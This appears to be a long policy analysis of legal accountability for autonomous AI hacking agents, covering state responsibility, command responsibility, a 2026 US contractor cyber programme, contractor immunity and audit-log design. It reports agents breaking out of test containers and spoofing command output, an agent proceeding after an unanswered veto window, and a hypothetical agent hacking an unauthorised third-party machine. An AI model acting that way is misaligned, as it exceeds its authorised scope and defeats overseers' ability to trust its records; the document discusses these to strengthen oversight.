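
A government could plead force majeure, an excuse in Article 23 for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to meet an obligation. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. In the clinic case, the command launched the agent without blocking its access to other machines, so the plea would probably fail on both grounds.

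The clinic's government would have more trouble showing that the operation broke an international obligation. Some states regard interference with the working of computers on their territory as a violation of their sovereignty, and the lost patient records would help such a claim. Britain has doubted that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. According to *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, autonomy raises few new legal questions here. But it makes breaches more likely, because AI systems are more likely to have unintended effects.

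### Why effective control matters only for outsiders

Lawyers who discuss autonomous weapons often ask whether the state had "effective control" of what happened. That test belongs to Article 8, which covers private people and groups who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the test to the contras, rebels the United States had funded and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

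If the same test applied to a military command's own agent, a state could argue that it lost effective control once the agent entered an air-gapped network. A command could then reduce its state's responsibility by supervising its agents less. Article 4 avoids this result because it doesn't depend on control of the particular act.

Two papers from October 2026, one by Malik and colleagues and one by Nayak and colleagues, correctly argue that Article 4, not Article 8, governs an autonomous system run by a military cyber command. Nayak and colleagues slightly overstate the commission's commentary when they write that it adopts the effective control test over the looser "overall control" test, which a war crimes tribunal used in 1999. The commentary distinguishes the two cases but leaves the necessary degree of control to be judged on the facts.

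Article 8 would apply if a government gave its agent to volunteer hackers. Under the commentary, the state's responsibility for an unauthorised act would then depend on whether the act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it. The detour through the hosting company would probably be incidental, since its only purpose was to reach the approved server. If the volunteers had used the agent to steal from the company's customers, the theft would not be incidental.

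Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty that would weaken the present law by adding an excuse that Article 7 does not contain. The treaty would make a state responsible for harm that an autonomous system causes within its authorised parameters. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the system's human-control score was above the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters.

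The clinic case shows how easily a state could use it. If the command were 90 percent sure that the hacking group's server was not civilian, the pass mark would be only 0.35 (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.28), below even Stuxnet's score of 0.44. A command that had made the server the agent's only permitted target could then argue that the break-in at the hosting company was outside the agent's parameters, and the state would owe nothing.

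### Intent and recklessness

Personal guilt for international crimes depends mainly on the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States has not joined the treaty, but the court can try crimes that anyone commits on a member state's territory.

The original clinic accident is not a war crime, because war crimes require an armed conflict. Suppose the same operation takes place during a war, the shared machine also runs a hospital's system for dispensing medicines, and two patients die when it fails.

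Under Article 30 of the statute, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. That includes knowing that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sends an agent to shut down a hospital and kill its patients meets this test, just as one who fires a missile at them would. Nobody in the earlier hospital example meets it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) conclude in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that commanders generally lack intent and knowledge when a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing environment.

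Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, would fit a commander who launched the agent after it had failed its tests. But as Buchan and Tsagourias note, ICC judges have held that the statute's mental requirements do not include recklessness.

The ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, set a lower standard for convicting people who give orders. In its 2004 appeal judgment on Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, it held that a person is guilty of ordering a crime if they give an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit the crime in carrying it out. Awareness of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough, since every military order carries some risk.

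This test is hard to apply to agents with a measured error rate. If an agent attacks a hospital system once in 5,000 runs, the risk in any one run is far from substantial. But a commander who orders 10,000 runs accepts an 86 percent chance of at least one such attack. The judgment does not settle whether to assess the risk of each order or of the whole campaign.

### What a commander should have known

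Command responsibility makes commanders guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly;
- the commander knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known";
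- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power.

Effective control here means the ability to prevent or punish crimes, so it is a different test from the one in the contras case.

The ICTY's statute used the phrase "had reason to know". Blaškić's trial judges held that a commander who was ignorant through negligence met this standard. The appeal judges disagreed, ruling that a commander was liable only if available information would have put them on notice of their subordinates' offences, and that neglecting to find out was not enough. The Independent reported that the appeal judges, who also reassessed the evidence, cut Blaškić's sentence from 45 years to nine.

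Article 28 seems to require more of commanders. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, interpreted "should have known" to mean that commanders must take active steps to find out what their troops are doing.

Malik and colleagues argue that, under the Blaškić judgment, knowing what a system could do is not enough to establish responsibility. They quote the judgment's phrase "any kind of risk", but it comes from the passage on ordering crimes, not the one on command responsibility. They are right that the judges rejected negligence, but the judges did not hold that knowledge of a risk never counts. In a later judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network, the Rwanda tribunal asked whether the information was "sufficiently alarming" to warn of similar crimes and justify further inquiry.

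Knowing that an agent sometimes exceeds its limits may therefore be enough, depending on what else the commander knew. The likely answers below assume that a subordinate committed a crime.

| The commander's knowledge | "Had reason to know" | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in general sometimes exceed their limits | Probably not enough | Probably not enough by itself |
| The commander never asked for tests, so no results exist | Not enough | Possibly enough |
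| An unread report on the commander's desk shows repeated attacks on hospital systems | Probably enough | Enough |
| The commander knows that the same unit's agent hit a hospital last month | Probably enough | Enough |

AI may also mean that commanders are expected to know more. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) observes that AI tools can now model how an attack would spread through connected systems such as electricity and water. A commander who had such a tool and ignored it could not easily claim that harm to a hospital was unforeseeable.

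The main obstacle is the assumption that a subordinate committed a crime. In the hospital example, the operator meant no harm and the agent can't form criminal intent. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest treating the agent itself as a subordinate, because it works within a system of command much as a soldier does. The comparison is a good guide to the commander's duties, which include testing, supervising and stopping the agent. But treating the agent as a subordinate doesn't make its actions a crime, and Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

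Malik and colleagues do not address this obstacle when they define command attribution, their term for a commander's responsibility. The definition covers any commander who foresaw, or should have foreseen, the kinds of things the system would do but did not take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. Article 28, by contrast, requires that the commander's forces actually committed crimes.

Command responsibility still applies if a person takes part in the attack. If the operator sees the agent inside the hospital's system, understands that patients will die and lets it continue, the operator may be guilty of a war crime. A commander who should have known that operators were doing this could also be guilty. The head of a civilian intelligence agency would be harder to convict, because the statute requires proof that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information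 that clearly indicated them.

### Discipline when nobody committed a crime

Armed forces can punish carelessness without proving a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. An attack can therefore cause serious harm without anyone being guilty of a war crime, even when people make every decision.

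A person can be disciplined only for failing to carry out a duty. American military law makes neglect of duty an offence even without intent to cause harm. In the clinic case, a superior could blame the operator for reading the status feed too late if the operator had orders to watch it continuously. The official who signed the package could be at fault for leaving out a limit on routes if a rule required one. If no such orders or rules existed, everyone may have done their job even though the clinic lost its records.

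### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about learning machines in general, not weapons in particular.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, fully predict what it will do.
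3. They therefore cannot fairly bear responsibility for everything it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so it will face harms for which nobody is responsible.

In a 2007 article, "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and asks who that would be when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they did not make its choice. The commander's orders did not determine the choice either. The machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

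Sparrow's argument applies to the hospital example, but it would not rule out the original clinic operation, in which nobody died. Malik and colleagues restate the problem in legal terms. An autonomous system carries out the attack but can't have a guilty mind, and a commander can deny knowing what it would do because time passes between authorisation and attack. The system may also act too fast to give any warning of the harm.

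### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

The most common reply is that commanders are responsible for deciding to use the agent. They may be unable to predict its exact steps, but they can often predict the kind of harm it might do. Nobody in the clinic case could have named the hosting company in advance, but after the Hugging Face incident, any competent planner should expect that an agent may look for another way in if its first route is blocked. Someone chose to launch the agent without blocking its access to other people's machines, and that person can be held responsible for the choice.

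The law already takes a similar view of mines. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) discusses when civilian hackers lose their legal protection from attack. Under the guidance it examines, a person who lays a mine can directly cause the harm it does, even though chance affects who steps on it. Saito, Godsoe and Phan think an AI agent is different if a person sets only the goal and the agent makes the decisions that lead to harm. They recommend measuring how much the person had decided at launch, which current AI governance tools do not record. In the clinic case, people had decided the target and the deadline but not the route.

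This reply is convincing when the decision to deploy was careless. It is weaker if the command tested the agent thoroughly, blocked every unlisted machine and still had an accident because of an unknown flaw. The commander took a risk, but perhaps a reasonable one, and it would be unfair to equate that with choosing to harm a hospital.

### Assigning responsibility beforehand

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would guarantee that an inquiry had someone to question, and an officer whose career was at stake might insist on better tests.

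But no court should imprison someone for a crime merely because they signed an agreement. The signer might also be a junior operator with little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Assigning specific duties before an operation would be fairer. One named person could be responsible for the list of permitted machines, another for checking that the software enforces it, and a third for stopping the agent. Each would be accountable only for their own work, and only if they had the time and authority to do it. In the clinic case, an investigator could then have asked who was supposed to block access to other people's machines. This would let investigators trace many otherwise unexplained accidents to a failure of duty, but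 it would not compensate the clinic.

### War torts

In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause disasters that look like war crimes even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof therefore proposed that states should have to pay for "war torts", or serious violations of the law of war, without proof that any individual was at fault. A 2022 article extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in war.

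Crootof's proposal adds less than it may seem to for unlawful harm, because a state can already be responsible without intent. It would help victims more after lawful accidents, for which states owe nothing under the law of state responsibility. The proposal is limited to armed conflict, so it would cover the hospital example but not the original clinic case. To cover peacetime operations, governments that use agents would have to accept a wider rule.

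Space law has a precedent for such a rule. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

Governments may be less willing to accept such a rule for hacking, because paying a claim would mean admitting to a secret operation. Supporters could answer that a fund run by a neutral body might pay victims without publishing the details. But Canada knew whose satellite had crashed, while the clinic might never learn which state caused its outage.

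## Contractors that build and operate hacking agents

The state behind the clinic's outage might not have built or even run the agent. Private companies develop the strongest AI models, and governments have long bought hacking tools from contractors. In August 2026, the United States ordered a programme in which companies will themselves hack foreign criminal groups under government direction.

A company can take part in state hacking in four ways.

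| Role | Who controls the agent | What the company answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a general AI model | The government, unless the supplier can still limit or stop the model | Faults it knew about, and its contract |
| Building a hacking tool | The government unit that runs it, within limits the builder designed | Defects in the design |
| Running the tool under official direction | The company's staff, within a scope that officials set | Staying within the scope |
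| Proposing targets | Nobody yet | The evidence against the target |

The company picked for ECHOTRIBBLE would be a builder if soldiers ran the finished agents. A single firm can also propose a target, build the agent and run it. Such a firm has a commercial interest in finding more targets, and the official who signs the package may have only the firm's evidence to rely on.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

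President Trump ordered the programme in the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), justifies it by citing the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had suggested a milder approach after the March cyber strategy came out, when he denied wanting companies to engage "in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported.

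The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center, a homeland security body. Two executive directors oversee it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Only private American companies can join, and each needs a contract with one of the two departments. The departments must vet a company's staff, premises and technical skill, and reassess the company at least once a year. The memorandum calls for both small and large companies, but also for "proven performance of cyber operations". Few start-ups could have built that record lawfully unless they had worked for a government or as penetration testers.

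Companies may carry out both surveillance and effects operations. Their targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans, the American government or American interests. The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reads this as a ban on targeting state-associated groups. The exclusion is narrower than that, so a gang that spends half its time working for Russian intelligence could still be a permitted target. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that criminals are hard to distinguish from the state in Russia.

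Companies can sign commercial agreements with other businesses and with public agencies, which pass them information about threats. The company then proposes an operation to the center. After that, the main rules are:

- Both directors must review every operations package, and the company may not act until it has written approval and direction.
- The directors may not approve operations that result in "Critical Outcomes". An action counts as one if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law.
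- A company that discovers activity beyond the approved limits must stop the operation, follow procedures to minimise the intrusion, and notify the center immediately. The center then tells the Justice Department.
- A company that comes to believe an approved operation may produce a Critical Outcome must also notify the center immediately.
- The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

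The duty to stop applies to operations that exceed their limits. If a company begins to fear that an operation still within its limits will kill someone, it must report this, but the memorandum does not expressly require it to stop while it waits for an answer. The operating procedures could easily add that requirement.

The memorandum also leaves unclear who will carry out the operations. It defines participants as companies that will "conduct cyber operations", but elsewhere it refers to operations by the departments' own personnel. *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain Cyber Operations*, an alert from the law firm Paul Weiss, concludes that companies might carry out the operations or only support officials who do, and that which role they have affects who bears the risk.

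### Operating procedures that nobody has published

The memorandum gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to establish operating procedures, and they cannot approve any operation that does not comply with them. According to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the administration was still laying the groundwork on 15 October and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies. As of early December, there was no sign that the procedures had been published. The directors may have finished them privately, since parts must follow a classified annex and the memorandum does not require publication. It is therefore unknown whether any company has carried out an operation.

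Hardy (2026) observes in *Missed the Marque* that journalists quickly called the companies "cyber privateers". Privateers were private ships that governments licensed to capture enemy vessels. They generally found their own targets and kept a share of what they took. The companies in this programme would need approval for each operation, and nobody has announced what they would earn from it.

### Whether the rules could work for an agent

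The White House memorandum does not mention AI. Its one instruction on automation is for the National Coordination Center to use it to streamline the programme "wherever appropriate". *License to Hack?* (2026), an alert from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, treats this as encouragement to automate and warns that AI agents make a company more likely to exceed its approved limits. But the instruction is addressed to the center, so the most obvious use of automation is in paperwork. The procedures must include standard templates for proposing targets and preparing packages, and an AI system could fill these in or screen them. One AI system might then write a package, a second check it and a third carry it out.

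The two directors would still have to review each package, and they would soon run out of time. At half an hour each, they could review 16 in an eight-hour day. If agents helped companies propose 200 a day, the directors would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

A company's duty to stop depends on what it "discovers". Suppose a contractor runs the agent in the clinic case, and the approved package rules out other people's machines. The contractor discovers the breach only when its operator reads the line about an intermediate host, after the clinic's records have gone offline. The procedures should treat a company as having discovered whatever its agent recorded, or require software that automatically stops the agent at the limits of the approved package. They should also require someone to tell the victim, because the memorandum does not require this.

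The ban on Critical Outcomes has a different weakness. It covers only harms that are "likely", and likelihood is apparently judged separately for each action. The ban therefore permits a package with a 1 percent chance of killing someone. It also permits a hundred such packages, although together they have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one death if the risks are independent. Agents worsen this problem because they make it easy to run a hundred operations.

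The bond may be too small to change a company's behaviour. In the earlier invented example, a gateway that blocked unlisted machines cost $20,000 per operation, and without it one operation in 50 caused an accident. A company that lost a $1 million bond after each accident would lose an average of $20,000 per operation, the same as the price of the gateway. It would save money by leaving the gateway out if the government missed even a few accidents or decided that some did not breach the contract. The memorandum also sets aside none of the forfeited money for victims.

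### Arguments over the programme

The case for using companies is that they would add capacity. CSIS points out that government hackers are already fully occupied, while some firms own vast infrastructure and have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. Contractors have supplied the government with tools and access for years, and Microsoft has a unit that uses legal means to dismantle criminals' infrastructure. CSIS therefore supports the programme in principle, but it wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets and start with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That would also be a sensible first task for agents, since officials could return money taken from the wrong wallet more easily than they could repair a clinic's damaged server.

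Critics doubt that the programme would be faster or better informed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises a discussion among five specialists. Jason Kikta called it "farcical" to expect companies to identify attackers better than the NSA does. His point is fair when comparing whole organisations, but a company may well see an attack on its own customers first. Nicholas Leiserson argued that the government must check each operation against others already under way, or a company might spoil an investigation just before an indictment. Those checks would use up the time that hiring companies was supposed to save. An agent makes this problem worse, because the faster it can act, the larger the share of an operation spent waiting for clearance.

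Companies may also attract retaliation. Crowell & Moring describes an operation against Flax Typhoon, a hacking campaign based in China, in which the hackers struck back with a flood of traffic and stopped only when they learned they were attacking the FBI. A small contractor doesn't have the FBI's reputation to deter attackers.

### Eight safeguards for agents

Theo Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote the Just Security article on the programme. Bearman expects the administration to be open to AI operations and proposes eight minimum conditions for them:

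1. realistic tests on secure ranges before deployment;
2. certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress;
3. monitoring in real time, during tests as well as operations;
4. built-in means for operators to intervene, constrain the system or shut it down, and training in how to use them;
5. detailed logs that nobody can alter;
6. a narrower set of targets, for which the benefit clearly outweighs the risk;
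7. stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness;
8. stricter reporting of operations that exceed their limits, both to Congress and, as far as possible, to the public.

The third and fourth conditions would do the most to make the memorandum's duty to stop workable, because a company can stop an agent only if it can see what the agent is doing and reach it. The seventh would help with the weakness of the bond. None of the eight expressly requires the package to limit the agent's methods, so a contractor could meet every condition and still argue that the detour through the hosting company was within its scope. Bearman would allow the conditions to change if techniques for controlling agents improve.

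### Section 613 of the Senate intelligence bill

Section 613 of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S.4615, 2026), would bar an intelligence agency from providing "intelligence or support" for an offensive cyber operation by a nongovernmental entity. The ban would not apply if the entity is working on behalf of that same agency, under its authority and supervision, or if the President has authorised the entity to conduct the operation.

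The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May, three months before the President's memorandum, and the bill's exceptions may not cover work done under the memorandum. If the NSA gave a company intelligence for an operation it was running for the Justice Department, the first exception would not apply, because the company would not be working for the NSA. The second would apply only if the memorandum counted as the President's authorisation. The President set up the programme but left individual operations to the two directors, so a lawyer could argue either way.

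The definitions are also very broad. An offensive operation includes any activity in cyberspace that "affects" a computer the entity neither owns nor lawfully operates, along with any preparation for it. That could cover much of what a contractor's agent does before it causes any damage. A nongovernmental entity is anything outside the United States government, which would include allied countries' intelligence services if read literally. The section restricts only the agencies' support for operations, so it would not stop anyone from supplying a model or a tool.

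The bill is not law. The committee filed its written report on 5 August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4615 (119th)*, and the tracking site Modern Action lists the bill as waiting for action by the full Senate. In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version, which would provide much more money for advanced AI models in intelligence collection and cyber operations, ExecutiveGov reported.

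### When a contractor can share the government's protection

Contractors risk criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The memorandum describes the programme's work as part of federal law enforcement, evidently to bring it within section 1030(f), the exception in the American hacking law. ComplexDiscovery notes that the exception does not mention private companies, and that no prosecution or lawsuit has tested whether it covers them. Even if it does, companies could face claims under other laws. Paul Weiss adds that a company under government control might count as a state actor, and so could need a warrant for some surveillance.

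The Supreme Court set out a defence for contractors in *Yearsley* (1940). A company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and landowners complained that the work had washed away part of their land. The court held that the contractor was not liable if Congress had validly authorised the work and the contractor had simply carried it out.

*Campbell-Ewald* (2016) shows the limits of that defence. The Navy had hired an advertising company to text recruiting messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. A subcontractor compiled the list and sent messages to more than 100,000 people, including Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed. The court ruled that contractors do not share the government's full immunity, and that a contractor that violates both the law and the government's explicit instructions gets no protection.

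Lawyers often misleadingly call the *Yearsley* protection "derivative immunity". In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), a case about a private immigration detention centre, the Supreme Court treated it as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A contractor whose defence fails before trial therefore cannot appeal immediately and may have to go through the whole trial first. A hacking contractor could have to hand over evidence about its tools, unless the government persuaded the court to protect the information as a state secret.

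These cases fit AI agents badly, because the reason for using an agent is that it can exercise discretion. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told an Institute for Security and Technology audience that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions and use no discretion. If the package in the clinic case had prohibited using other people's machines, the contractor would be in much the same position as Campbell-Ewald, whose subcontractor had also gone beyond the client's instructions. If the package had approved any route to the server, the contractor would have a good defence. The actual package did neither, so a court could decide either way.

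A careful contractor should therefore want precise packages and an agent that cannot act outside them. The government has the opposite incentive, because strict rules make it easier to sue the government when an employee breaks them. The clinic's owners might also have a better chance of winning a suit against a contractor than against the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for injuries abroad protects the United States but not its contractors.

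Companies that only build the agent have a separate defence. In *Boyle* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
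- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

An agent's behaviour comes largely from training, so it is hard to say what a "reasonably precise" specification would look like. A government would make the kind of design decision *Boyle* requires if it approved a list of tools, permitted machines and stopping rules, but not if it asked only for an agent able to "neutralise" targets, which would leave the design to the supplier. The duty to warn is easier to apply. A builder could not rely on *Boyle* if its tests had shown the agent exceeding its limits and it kept the results from the government. The defence also might not cover tools for a Justice Department programme, because it grew out of military procurement and courts have disagreed about extending it to other equipment.

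None of these defences binds a foreign court. The close government direction that protects the company may also make the United States responsible for the company's hacking, because the control that the memorandum requires could count as state control under Article 8 of the rules on state responsibility.

### NSO Group

In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli hacking contractor that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, in a US federal court for using WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign states and should share their immunity. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2021 because a private company is not a foreign state, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

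In December 2024 the trial judge found NSO liable under the hacking law and for breach of contract. A jury then awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the losses, but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The ban may matter more to NSO than the damages, because its business is breaking into phones. NSO appealed.

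NSO had long maintained that its customers operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's lawyers replied with evidence that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. A company that sells access to a hacking agent could be in the same position, since a customer who supplies a target and a goal leaves nearly all the hacking to the company's system. An American contractor working for the Justice Department would have better defences than NSO, which worked for foreign governments and could not use section 1030(f). But the contractor would need to show that officials directed the operation, and the fact that an official entered a target would be weak evidence of that.

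### Limits set by model suppliers

Companies that supply general models can restrict how a government uses them by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks, or keeping a technical means of suspending or changing the model. The US government has recently acted against contractual limits and against suppliers keeping the means to suspend or change their models.

Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" in their contracts. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon already used, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary could exploit. Anthropic sued. In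 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon had other suppliers available. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their technology available on classified systems, according to Just Security. The article also cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos, a powerful model it had not made generally available, for offensive cyber operations. That would not necessarily contradict Anthropic's position, since neither of its two limits covered hacking foreign computers. It is less clear whether the limit on autonomous weapons would cover an agent that disables servers by itself, because the Pentagon's directive does not treat such an agent as an autonomous weapon.

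NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, has a rule against unapproved changes to military AI systems that also denies suppliers the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" them. Under the memorandum, agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely saw the rule on contracts as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle over such limits.

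The rule covers the capability to interfere, whatever the supplier intends. For example, a supplier's monitoring system might automatically suspend any agent that starts to alter hospital records. This could protect the hospital, but it is also a capability to prevent use. The government might be able to permit it, though the memorandum's phrase "knowledge and approval" may apply only to modifications. A refusal that the supplier trained into the model before delivery is harder to classify, because it takes effect without further action by the supplier.

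Opponents of supplier limits argue that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to defend the country. They say a company's executives answer to shareholders, may know nothing about the operation, and could endanger soldiers by withdrawing a model partway through. They compare these companies to rifle makers, who do not choose targets. NSPM-11 makes a version of this argument when it bases public trust in the military on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

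People who see the limits as a useful check reply that "any lawful use" lets the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret and under laws written before agents existed. A company is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms. It may also know better than its customer where a model fails. Anthropic said it objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because current models were not reliable enough for them.

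Supplier limits are a weak check on the state, though. A government can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did, and a supplier may be unable to see how its model behaves on a classified network. A company that depends on government contracts also has a financial reason to give in. Legislatures should decide which operations a government may conduct, because they can bind every supplier and agency.

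Limits based on reliability are easier to defend. A supplier that refuses to let its model attack without supervision because the model fails one time in 50 is warning the customer about a known danger, as a helicopter maker should under *Boyle*. It should give that warning before the sale, in terms that the approving official and the reviewing lawyer can understand. A switch that lets the supplier stop the agent remotely is a poor substitute for the warning, since the supplier cannot tell whether stopping an agent halfway would prevent an accident or cause one. But if suppliers give up that switch, the command needs its own switch that works during an operation.

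## Records that show what an agent did and who approved it

After a switch stops an agent, somebody still has to work out what went wrong. In the clinic case, the operator might blame the package, the official might blame the agent, and a contractor might blame the model it bought. To settle such a dispute, an investigator needs an audit log, a protected record of what the agent was told, what it did and who approved it. After a human operation, an investigator can also question the team, but a model keeps no memory of a finished operation, so its answers would be guesses based on whatever record the investigator gave it.

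### What the log has to contain

| What an investigator must prove | Fields in the log |
|---|---|
| Who approved what | The official's identity and signature, the exact text of the package, the time and the expiry date |
| What the agent was told | Its standing instructions, the operator's instructions and any messages from other agents |
| Which model and tools it used | The model version, settings, safeguards and tools, and a number for this particular run |
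| What it did to which machine | Each command, its time, the machine's address and owner, and whether the package lists that machine |
| What the effect was | The machine's reply, later checks by staff and any report from a victim |
| Whether anyone could have stopped it | The alerts on screen, the person on duty, the state of the connection and any order to stop |

The fields about stopping the agent are easy to leave out, because logs normally record events, not failures to intervene. Messages from other agents matter because they can look like approvals. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that an agent had announced a risky step and given the other agents about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, and it went ahead. A log that recorded only "no veto" would not show that no person had been asked.

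Here is an invented log for the clinic case. The last two columns are explained below.

| Entry | Time | Who acted | What happened | Machine | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Official 17 | Signs the package: disable server A within a week | A, listed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:42:10 | Operator 52 | Starts agent 3, model version 8, with the order "disable server A" | None | 7c1e | a40b |
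| 3 | 10:15:31 | Agent 3 | Tries to connect; server refuses | A, listed | a40b | 19d2 |
| 4 | 10:17:02 | Agent 3 | Exploits a flaw in management software and gets in | B, not listed | 19d2 | e6f5 |
| 5 | 10:21:44 | Agent 3 | Changes a shared setting; a service stops | B, not listed | e6f5 | 3b90 |

The log shows when the agent moved from the approved server to someone else's machine, and that almost five minutes passed before it did any damage. A person could have stopped it in that time, but the entries do not show whether the operator had an alert on the screen. They also do not mention the clinic, because the agent had no information about it. They do not establish whether entry 4 was within the scope, because the package contained nothing about other people's machines.

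### Ways to protect the log

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, while changing a single character gives a different one. In an append-only log, the software can add entries but not change old ones. If each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, the entries form a chain:

hash of entry 4 = H(contents of entry 4, hash of entry 3)

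Suppose somebody rewrites entry 4 so that the agent appears to have attacked server A. The entry's hash will no longer match e6f5, the value stored in entry 5. (Real hashes are far longer.) To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later entry, which takes seconds for anyone who controls the whole log. The command should therefore send the latest hash to somebody outside the unit every few minutes. After that, nobody can change or remove the earlier entries without being found out. Just Security calls for "tamper-proof" logging of AI operations, but a hash chain only makes tampering evident and cannot prevent someone from destroying the log.

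A hash chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. METR found false command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The agents had broken out of the containers where their commands ran and interfered with the system that executed the commands. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" produced "SPOOFTEST" in the transcript, and a hash chain would have preserved that false result. All the cases METR noticed were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

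OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent had altered an entry already in the log. METR found no successful case of that either. To catch a false result, the command needs a second record from equipment the agent cannot reach, such as a network gateway. If the agent's log shows a connection to server A while the gateway shows one to the hosting company, the investigator knows something is wrong.

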